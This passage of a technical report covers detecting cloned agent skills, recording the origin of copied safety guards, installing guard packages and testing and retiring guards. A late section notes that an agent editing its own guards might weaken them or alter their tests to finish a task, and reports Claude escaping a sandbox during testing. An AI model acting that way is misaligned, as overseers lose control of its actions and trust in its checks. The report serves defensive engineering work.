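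Comparing each channel separately, such as code and metadata, helps identify copies when someone has changed one channel and left another alone. One developer copied a skill for testing websites' access controls and moved all 26 blocks of code out of the main file. A code comparison would have found nothing in common, but the metadata still named the original author.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues tested the SkillReuse detector on 150 pairs of clones and 150 pairs of unrelated skills. Half of the clones came from GitHub forks, where the derivation is known, and the researchers made the other half by altering real skills. SkillReuse found 139 of the 150 clones and raised 7 false alarms. The 11 clones it missed had all been heavily rewritten. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.939, but fell to 0.886 on a larger set of 450 pairs with harder cases.

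SkillReuse was run on 137,470 skills from a public marketplace. At the strictest threshold, 66.8% of the skills belonged to at least one clone pair, and 95.3% of the pairs linked different authors. Exact duplicates made up only 14.6%, so a hash search would miss most of the similarity.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues describe 66.8% as a conservative lower bound, but it may be too high. The detector scored about 5 billion pairs and reported 1.06 million as clones. If it wrongly linked one in 10,000 unrelated pairs, about 500,000 of those links would be false, nearly half the total. A benchmark with 150 unrelated pairs is too small to measure an error rate that low, and the researchers acknowledge that precision may differ in a collection where nearly all pairs are unrelated. The largest group of linked skills contained 61,651 skills, or 45% of the collection, and these cannot plausibly all be copies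 of one another. The 14.6% is a safer minimum, and checking a sample of the marketplace pairs by hand would show how much higher the true figure is.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues also warn that clone detection shows only that two skills are similar. To show that one skill came from another, an investigator needs a fork relationship, commit dates or a credit to the original author.

Two skills can also match without sharing the relevant passage. Zhu, Guo and colleagues started from 938 skills containing security-related code, such as attack strings for testing, and followed 16,587 links to their clones. Only 16% of the links led to a skill with the same kind of code. In a separate check, skills that closely resembled known malware usually contained the legitimate text that the malware had copied, without the malicious addition. A clone of a skill with a good safety rule may likewise lack the rule,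 so a maintainer has to read the clone to check.

### Skills rewritten by a language model

Rewriting a skill used to take effort, but a language model can now replace all its wording and code in one request. SkillTrace looks for evidence that may survive such a rewrite. It compares two skills' wording, their code and commands, and their procedures. A procedure consists of what triggers the skill, which steps follow and what passes between them. A language model extracts it once, when the skill enters the collection, for about one cent.

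Unrelated skills for the same job also have things in common, so each comparison has its own threshold, set at a level that only 5% of such pairs exceed. If $s_i$ is the score on comparison $i$ and $\tau_i$ its threshold, the overall score is

$$\max_i \frac{s_i}{\tau_i}$$

SkillTrace divides a pair's scores for wording, code and procedure by their thresholds, which are 0.172, 0.139 and 0.406, and flags the pair if any ratio is 1 or more. If a rewritten skill scores 0.15, 0.10 and 0.60, the ratios are 0.87, 0.72 and 1.48. SkillTrace would flag the pair and report procedure as the reason. Averaging the scores could have hidden the match in procedure.

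Chen, Wang and colleagues tested SkillTrace on 820 copies, many of which they had altered with a language model, and 751 pairs of independent skills. SkillTrace found 88% of the copies, and 91% of the pairs it flagged were copies. Among skills that a model had fully rewritten, SkillTrace found 78%, token overlap 32% and ssdeep 2%.

SkillTrace also flagged about 10% of independent skills that did the same job, which would produce far too many false alarms in a large marketplace. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore used only wording and code to select pairs when they searched 36,446 public skills. The search found 3,030 pairs that a comparison of whole packages would have missed, but it does not show how many rewritten copies exist. They treat these results as candidates for human review.

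Rewritten guards are probably harder to trace than rewritten skills. A skill with ten steps in an unusual order can be recognized by that order, but nearly every deletion guard checks a path and then refuses or asks for confirmation. Chen, Wang and colleagues say that such generic patterns alone should not count as evidence of reuse.

### Ways to record an origin

A developer who copies a guard knows where it came from and could record that in one line, but few do. He et al. found a commit message stating in ordinary prose that a file came from a named source in only 0.03% of copy events. Most of the copies with a recorded version referred to an upstream commit, mainly in communities such as Linux, Chromium and Android. Of the copied hardware drivers and related files, 20.5% had a recorded version, compared with 1.97% of all copies. Linux kernel workflows require such references, so a project's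 rules probably make a considerable difference.

Developers can choose among several kinds of record:

| Method | What it stores | Can it cover a twenty-line snippet? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit reference | The identifier of the upstream commit, in the commit message | Yes, but it stays behind if someone copies the code again |
| Vendoring metadata file | Usually a library's name, address, version and licence, and sometimes local changes | Possibly, though projects mostly use these files for whole libraries |
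| SPDX snippet record | The position of a passage within a file, its licence and copyright; a comment can name the source | Yes |
| CycloneDX pedigree | The ancestors, commits and patches of a component | Only by describing the file that contains it |
| Software Heritage identifier | A hash of the exact content, with optional repository and line numbers | Yes |
| Installer record for a skill | Where and when the installer got the skill | Only as part of the whole skill |

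SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for listing what a program contains. An SPDX snippet record is the closest fit for a pasted guard, but it locates the guard by its position in the file. If someone adds code above the guard, the recorded position becomes wrong unless a tool updates it.

Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, calculates each identifier from the content it refers to, so anyone can check that they have the right text. The identifier stays valid if the original repository moves or disappears. However, an identifier for the original code does not describe what the new project changed in its copy.

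For a short guard, a comment directly above the code is probably the most useful record, because anyone who copies the code again is likely to copy the comment too. It should name the repository, the file and the commit. The header in SGLang's file named vLLM as the source but gave no version, so a maintainer could tell where to look for fixes but not which ones the copy already had. He and colleagues propose a check that runs when a developer commits copied code and saves the source's address, the upstream commit and any local changes. Developers would then not have to remember to record these details themselves.

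### A record for a guard

These formats all describe where code came from, but none has a dedicated place for what a guard is supposed to stop or which model it was tested with. A guard can go stale when either changes. The following record is a proposal that combines existing practices, not an established standard. The entries for the deletion guard are invented.

| Field | Entry for the deletion guard |
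|---|---|
| Source and version | `example/agent`, file `guards/delete.py`, commit `3f9c2e1`, copied on May 4, 2026; error message reworded |
| Purpose | Stop the deletion tool from removing files outside the project folder |
| Threat model | Covers mistakes by the model. Does not cover prompt injection or a model that keeps trying after a refusal |
| Models and settings tested | Model A on Linux, with the deletion tool only. Not tested on Windows or macOS |
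| Known gaps | Compares the beginnings of paths, so it treats `project-old` as part of `project`. Does not follow links. Does not check shell commands or scripts |
| Owner | The maintainer of the file tools |
| Review date | March 1, 2027, or earlier if the model, the tools or the people who can instruct the agent change |

Commit references and vendoring files give the source and version. The guard shared on LM Studio's site has a comment about its threat model, and ToolRegistry Hub's documentation lists known gaps. Many projects already keep a file that assigns an owner to each part of the code. A field for models and settings is less common. It would have helped in Anthropic's text about medicine doses, which never names the model it is for.

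With the source and version, a maintainer can list every later change to the upstream file with one command in a copy of the upstream repository:

```
git log 3f9c2e1..HEAD -- guards/delete.py
```

If upstream has fixed the path comparison, the fix will be in that list, even if nobody published a warning. Without the commit, the maintainer would have to compare the copy with old versions of the file to find its source, and rewording the message would have made that harder.

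The other fields help someone who wants to reuse the guard. For example, a developer whose agent has a general command tool can see that the guard does not check shell commands without reading the code.

The drawback is that the record is much longer than the guard. A developer could keep the full version in a separate file and put only the source, the commit and the threat model in a comment. The next person to copy the guard might leave out the file but would probably copy the comment.

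### What a recorded origin is worth

He and colleagues found that copies with a recorded origin were barely fresher than the others, with a Cliff's delta of −0.03. This means that if you pick a copy from each group at random, the one with a recorded origin is fresher about 51.5% of the time, ignoring ties.

The difference was much larger for copies linked to a pull request. Their median age was 2 days, compared with 175 days for the rest. Cliff's delta was −0.41, so a copy with a pull request would be fresher than one without about 70% of the time.

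These are ages at the moment of copying, so they do not show that records are useless or that pull requests keep copies current. A note saved at that moment cannot make the content any newer. Its main benefit would come later, when upstream publishes a fix. A fairer test would compare how many copies of vulnerable files later received the fix, with and without a recorded origin. He and colleagues do not report that comparison.

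Pull requests are associated with fresher copies, but the reason for copying could explain part of this. Among commits that explained why the developer copied something, those that embedded or patched an outside dependency used pull requests 38.1% of the time and copied content with a median age of 5 days. For patches carried between related projects, the figures were 7.5% and 45 days. Someone bringing in an urgent repair will tend to copy recent code whether or not anyone reviews it. Requiring a pull request for every copied guard might still help, because a reviewer can ask where the code came from, but this evidence does not show that it would make the copies fresher.

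A record makes it easier for maintainers to find a fix, but they have to learn elsewhere that the fix exists. The record can also become outdated if someone edits the guard without updating the record. When a new model makes both the original and the copy stale, the recorded source and version don't help. Only the entry for tested models would give a maintainer a reason to test the guard again.

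## Keeping guards current

A developer who has recorded where every guard came from still has to hear about fixes, install them and check that the guards work. Several practices reduce this work, but each deals with only some kinds of staleness. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from ordinary code and skills, not guards.

### Installing a guard instead of copying it

Installing a guard as a package lets fixes arrive with ordinary updates. This mainly helps with faults that upstream has already corrected, but it can also help against new attacks if the package's developers add rules for them.

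NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's LlamaFirewall are two such packages. LlamaFirewall looks for jailbreaks, checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal and scans the code the agent writes. Its developers, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, say that Meta uses it in production and that anyone who can write a text pattern or a prompt can add a scanner. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, launched in April 2026, checks tool calls against written rules.

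The release notes for Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit* show what users of such a package get from updates. Version 3.6.0, released in May, contained 319 fixes, including better path checks and a longer list of forbidden network addresses. It also replaced placeholder code for the toolkit's "privilege rings" with a working version. These rings are meant to limit what an agent may do according to how much it is trusted. Anyone who had copied the placeholder code would have a guard that enforced nothing and would not receive the fix through an update.

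An installed guard can still miss actions if it is in the wrong place. Toyoda and colleagues tested two guards, a module from Microsoft's toolkit and the permission checks built into the agent program Pi, on 15 fixed actions. The guards checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials by other routes.

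A package also has to work with the developer's framework. In June, Microsoft observed that organisations were rewriting the same policy for every framework they used, and proposed a shared format, the Agent Control Specification. A developer writes a policy once and uses a settings file to set which of eight points in the agent's run it applies to. In Microsoft's example, a rule against emailing outside recipients works the same way in a Python program and a Node program because both load the same core. Shared test cases check that the .NET and Rust versions also behave the same way. If many projects adopted the format, fewer developers would need to translate guards by hand, as PicoClaw's AI agent probably did with nanobot's denylist. The format was still in beta when Microsoft announced it.

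### When the supplier changes, stops or is compromised

Updates sometimes force users to change their own code. In June, Microsoft merged 45 Python packages into five, though the old names still redirect to the new ones. According to the PyPI page for *agent-governance-toolkit*, the toolkit's interfaces may change again before its general release. Updates can also be faulty. On April 22, Microsoft published three versions within 19 hours because the first lacked the encryption functions in its JavaScript package and the second still had an import error. Faults like these waste time, but a changed default is more dangerous because the program keeps running and the problem is less obvious.

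A package's makers can also abandon it. Protect AI's LLM Guard, which scans text entering and leaving a model, had about 60,000 weekly downloads in early 2026, according to Cloudsmith's *llm-guard*. Its last release was already seven months old. By October, Cankurt's *LLM Guard* reports, the project was archived and nobody was maintaining its code or models. Protect AI had earlier archived Rebuff, a prompt injection detector, and moved that work into LLM Guard, according to AppSecSanta, so anyone who switched from Rebuff to LLM Guard now has to switch again.

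An abandoned package goes stale much as a copy does. Ben, writing on the blog of the software vendor Grepture, gives the example of a scanner for leaked passwords and keys. Providers keep introducing new key formats, which the scanner won't recognise without updates. A package has the advantage over copies that a single fork can serve all its former users. Such a fork of LLM Guard is already available on PyPI, with security fixes the original lacks, but users have to learn about it and switch.

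It can be hard to tell whether a package has been abandoned. In May 2026, piwheels' *llamafirewall* showed no new release of LlamaFirewall in almost a year, while PyPI Stats' *llamafirewall* recorded about 6,300 downloads a month. Some software needs few updates, but that probably isn't true of a detector for new attacks.

The worst failure is a compromised supplier. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a Python package of checks for AI applications. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes the release to a worm that steals credentials and uses them to spread to other packages. Gurucul, citing the project's advisory, traces the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub token. Researchers noticed the malicious version within about two hours, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, and the package index PyPI then quarantined the project.

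A developer with a pasted copy of the guard would have been safe, but so would one who waited a few days before installing new releases. That is short compared with the median delay of 110 days that Hasan and colleagues found in projects with no sign of Dependabot. Waiting a few days makes sense as a default, except for fixes to flaws that attackers are already using.

A maintained package is usually better than a copy for a large guard, provided someone occasionally checks that it is still maintained. A small project that needs only a two-line path check may do better to keep those lines in its own code and test them, because a package can require other libraries, each of which can have its own vulnerabilities. LlamaFirewall, for example, requires PyTorch and Transformers, two large machine-learning libraries.

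### Tests for what to block and what to allow

A guard's tests are worth copying along with its code. A test suite for the deletion guard would contain actions to block, such as deleting a file in `project-old` or following a link to delete a file outside the project. It would also need actions to allow, such as deleting old build files inside the project, because otherwise a guard that blocked everything would pass.

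Some shared guards already come with tests. In Agent Threat Rules, a public collection of detection rules for agents, each rule includes test cases that show it works, according to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*. Anyone who copies a rule's file also gets its tests. The collection had 464 rules in June 2026 but only one listed maintainer, according to Snyk's *agent-threat-rules*, so it could be abandoned too.

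A list of fixed commands is useful after a change to the guard, the framework or the operating system. A new model may use different commands, so the developer also has to give it tasks in which it might propose an unsafe deletion. All the results in this table are invented:

| Test of a deletion guard | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands to block | 30 of 30 blocked | 30 of 30 blocked |
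| Fixed commands to allow | 30 of 30 allowed | 30 of 30 allowed |
| Unsafe deletions proposed in 200 tasks | 40 | 20 |
| Unsafe deletions blocked | 38 (95%) | 11 (55%) |
| Unsafe deletions that got through | 2 | 9 |
| Harmless deletions wrongly blocked | 3 of 150 | 4 of 160 |

As with models A and B in the catch-rate formula, the new model proposes fewer unsafe deletions, but more of them get past the guard. The developer should correct the guard and add the nine missed deletions to the fixed commands, so that a later change cannot bring the fault back unnoticed.

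The developer can count the deletions the guard missed by running the tasks in a disposable container with some files placed outside the project folder, then checking which of those files are gone.

A perfect score on a short list is weaker evidence than it looks. If a guard misses a fraction $p$ of unsafe actions, the chance that it blocks $n$ of them in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

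$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so a guard that blocks all 30 test actions could still miss about 10% of similar ones. The calculation assumes that the test actions are a random sample of the ones the guard will meet. It therefore says little about attackers, who look for the exceptions.

Testing that the guard is switched on is also worthwhile, because more than half of the guards and related settings confirmed by Zhu and colleagues were off by default. Before each run, Toyoda and colleagues tried one action that the guard should refuse, and continued only if it did. An agent framework could run the same check at startup.

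### Writing the requirement down first

A developer can test a guard only after deciding what it must stop. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that even researchers often skip this step. In 49 of the benchmarks, the agent received no safety rules, and in another 19 it received only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven had rules precise enough to check.

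Hong and colleagues then took the rules from two of the seven, one for an airline's customer service agent and one for a car's voice assistant. They added a third set, written mostly by language models, for an assistant that handles medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in scope, or 74%. All but five of these needed only simple measures, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Code could not enforce rules about tone, made-up information or common sense. For example, a rule against offering compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks requires judging what counts as asking.

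In the last part of the study, agents did the benchmarks' tasks with and without these checks in code. The prompt contained the full rules in both cases. In the runs without the checks, the researchers recorded each action that would have triggered one but let it go ahead.

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke a rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
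|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run broke a rule, but this doesn't show that the checks were correct or complete, because the same checks defined violations and prevented them. The agents completed more tasks with the checks in every row, although the two airline differences could be due to chance. The improvement may have come from the error messages, since an agent whose action was refused was told what the problem was and could try something else.

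Because the rules were exact, Hong and colleagues could also measure how changing the model affected violations. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut violations on the airline tasks from 52% to 20%, though they could not classify another 10% of the GPT-5 runs, so the true figure may be as high as 30%. After an upgrade, a developer can use the same record-only method to find out how often the new model would break each rule if the prompt were its only guard.

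The method mainly takes the work of writing the rules, plus about $80 for each benchmark run in this study. It best suits agents with a narrow job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, a group that includes coding agents, had checkable rules that applied to all tasks. But a coding agent's developer can start with a single rule, such as "Never delete a file outside the project folder", which is precise enough to test by itself.

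### Carrying fixes to copies

Upstream maintainers can help people who have already copied a guard, but the usual warning system was not designed for copied code. For example, MITRE's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) identifies the malicious guardrails-ai release by vendor, product and version, but a pasted guard includes none of these details.

An advisory could also name the copies that the upstream maintainers know about. When nanobot's maintainers fixed the check for lines with several commands, for instance, they could have mentioned that PicoClaw's guard was very similar. It would be better to warn the other project privately first, since a public fix can show attackers what to look for in unpatched copies. An advisory could include a test for the fault too, which someone who had renamed or rewritten the guard could run instead of comparing code.

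No published study seems to have measured whether advisories that name the copies of a flawed guard lead to faster fixes. The closest evidence comes from ShadowMQ, where developers fixed most of the affected programs after Oligo reported the flaw to each project. Contacting each project takes a lot of work, and it can't reach copies in private repositories.

The results for Dependabot suggest that automated pull requests work well for declared dependencies. A project could set up something similar for a copied guard if it had recorded the source file and commit. A scheduled job would check that file for later changes and open a pull request or an issue when it found one. Somebody would still have to read it, though, and PicoClaw's bot closed two proposals to strengthen the project's guard after they became inactive.

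Seddik recommends that platforms distribute skills as versioned references instead of copies. A reference names a source and an exact version, so a program can tell when a newer one exists. Agent Threat Rules' *Integrate* offers its rules in this way, as a package or as a Git submodule, which links to a particular commit in another repository.

References should not move to new versions automatically, because the modified copies in Seddik's data gained the ability to run commands mostly by switching versions. The owner should see what has changed before accepting a new version.

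Reviewers can also try to stop bad skills before people copy them. Seddik simulated this with the dated history of skill copying on GitHub. A model trained on data from before April 1, 2026 ranked repositories by how likely others were to copy from them. It based the ranking on each repository's number of skills, how often others had copied from it, its age and its GitHub stars. The simulation then removed every high-risk skill from the top 100 repositories and counted how many later adoptions this would have prevented, including copies of copies.

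Reviewing these 100 repositories prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 most starred repositories. The ranking also did better than stars when Seddik moved the cut-off date a month earlier or later. Even a ranking chosen with hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of these adoptions, because roughly half of them involved new skills.

"High-risk" here means that a skill came with executable files, approved tools in advance or told the agent to do something risky. Many such skills are legitimate, so a real reviewer would remove fewer of them and prevent fewer adoptions. The simulation did not include guards, but guard maintainers can still learn from it that popularity is a poor guide to where copies come from. A simple count of how often others had copied from a repository identified four times as many later copies as stars did.

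### Letting agents do the upkeep

Much of this work is tedious, so developers may want agents to do it. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents keep skills up to date when the software those skills describe changes. The study covered 105 new releases of 57 open-source projects, mostly AI software. For each release, the agent received the complete list of code changes and a set of skills written for the previous version. It had to correct or delete every outdated line and leave the rest alone.

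The researchers had marked the outdated lines in advance, a median of 92 per release. They scored each agent on recall (the share of outdated lines it changed) and precision (the share of its changes made to outdated lines). The F1 score combines the two.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Share of affected files found | Lines changed for each outdated line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 95% | 1.01 |
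| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 72.4% | 95% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 55.7% | 93% | 2.84 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.0% | 71.6% | 74% | 0.60 |
| Doubao Seed 2 Pro | 39.8% | 73.3% | 53% | 0.42 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 29.9% | 74.9% | 51% | 0.30 |

The weaker models mostly changed too few lines. MiniMax M2.5 changed only 22.6% of the outdated lines. GPT-5.4 changed the largest share, 74.6%, but in total it edited nearly three times as many lines as were outdated. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files to edit raised the average F1 score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

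Stronger models have come out since and would probably do better. But the agents had a full list of what had changed, which a guard's maintainer often lacks. The researchers also chose releases they knew had made some of the skills outdated, and did not test whether the updated skills worked.

An agent that edits a guard too little leaves the old fault in place, and one that edits it too much may delete a rule that still protects someone. Agents can still be useful for finding upstream changes, drafting a fix and suggesting tests.

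An agent that edits its own guards also has a conflict of interest. If a guard blocks its task, weakening the guard may be the easiest way to finish, and gu-log reports that Claude has escaped a sandbox during testing for a similar reason. An attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection could do more lasting harm, because a weakened guard would remain after the attack ended. The agent could also change the tests so that they still passed.

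The agent should therefore be able to propose changes to its guards but not install them. The guards' files and tests should be stored where the agent cannot change them, and the old tests should run on every proposal. A second model can help review proposals, but it may miss the same problems as the agent. If a change would allow an action that the tests currently require the guards to block, a person should have to approve it first.

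### Review dates and retirement

A review date helps with slow changes that produce no fix or warning, such as new users or new kinds of attack. The guard record described earlier has a field for this date and for the changes that should trigger an earlier review. Since providers withdraw commercial models about once a year, a yearly review is a reasonable minimum. A short review takes little effort, but there seems to be no research on whether review dates keep guards current.

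A review may also show that a guard is no longer worth keeping. Old guards interrupt work and can lead users to approve requests without reading them. The guard's log alone isn't enough to decide whether to keep it. The developer can learn more by setting the guard to only record, while a sandbox or another guard provides the protection, and checking whether the old guard would have caught anything its replacement missed.

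Suppose a deletion guard would have caught nothing extra in 10,000 tasks but wrongly stopped 100 harmless ones. By the rule for short test lists, it could still catch up to about 3 unsafe deletions per 10,000 tasks. If each of these would lose eight hours of work, the guard might save up to 24 hours. If each wrong stop wastes five minutes, the wrong stops waste a little over eight hours in total. These invented results are not enough to justify removing the guard. If the other guard already limited the loss from each unsafe deletion to ten minutes, removing this one would be sensible.

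This reasoning works for mistakes but not for attacks, which may be absent for months and then come all at once. A guard against attackers should stay in place until another guard covers the same actions.

Rules in prompts are easier to remove once code enforces them. Hong and colleagues suggest that a shorter prompt would save money and might help the model follow the remaining rules. They also see a reason to keep some enforced rules in the prompt, since these can help the model avoid actions the code would refuse. They did not test either idea.

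When upstream maintainers remove a guard, they should explain why in the commit message. Otherwise, someone who copied the guard may assume it was useless and delete their copy too, even if the maintainers removed it only because a new sandbox did the same job.

### What to do first

A small project should begin by writing down what each guard must stop and testing it with a few dozen actions, including some that it should allow. This might take an afternoon, and it is the only practice here that can reveal all three of coding faults, problems with a new model and problems with a new setting. The project also needs the tests to check whether an update has broken anything.

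Next, a small project should replace its larger copied guards with maintained packages, because a small team is unlikely to keep up with new attacks alone. It can let a tool propose updates and wait a few days before accepting them. For the short guards that remain, a comment naming the source and commit is enough, and the developer can check for upstream changes whenever the project switches models. The project can put off searching for copies of its guards elsewhere, since few people are likely to have copied from a small project.

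The first priority for a project that many others copy from should be to publish an advisory for every guard fix, with a test for the fault, even if the fix looks routine. This is the easiest way to help people who already have a copy, and one advisory may reach hundreds of them.

After that, the maintainers should offer the guard as a package so that new users don't need to copy it. They must first protect their release credentials, because one stolen token could harm every user at once. An ordinary mistake could do the same, as the calculation for ten identical guards showed, so the package needs a larger test suite than a small project's guard does. If the maintainers still have time, they can contact the owners of the most widely reused copies, since a fix there will also reach people who copy from them later.
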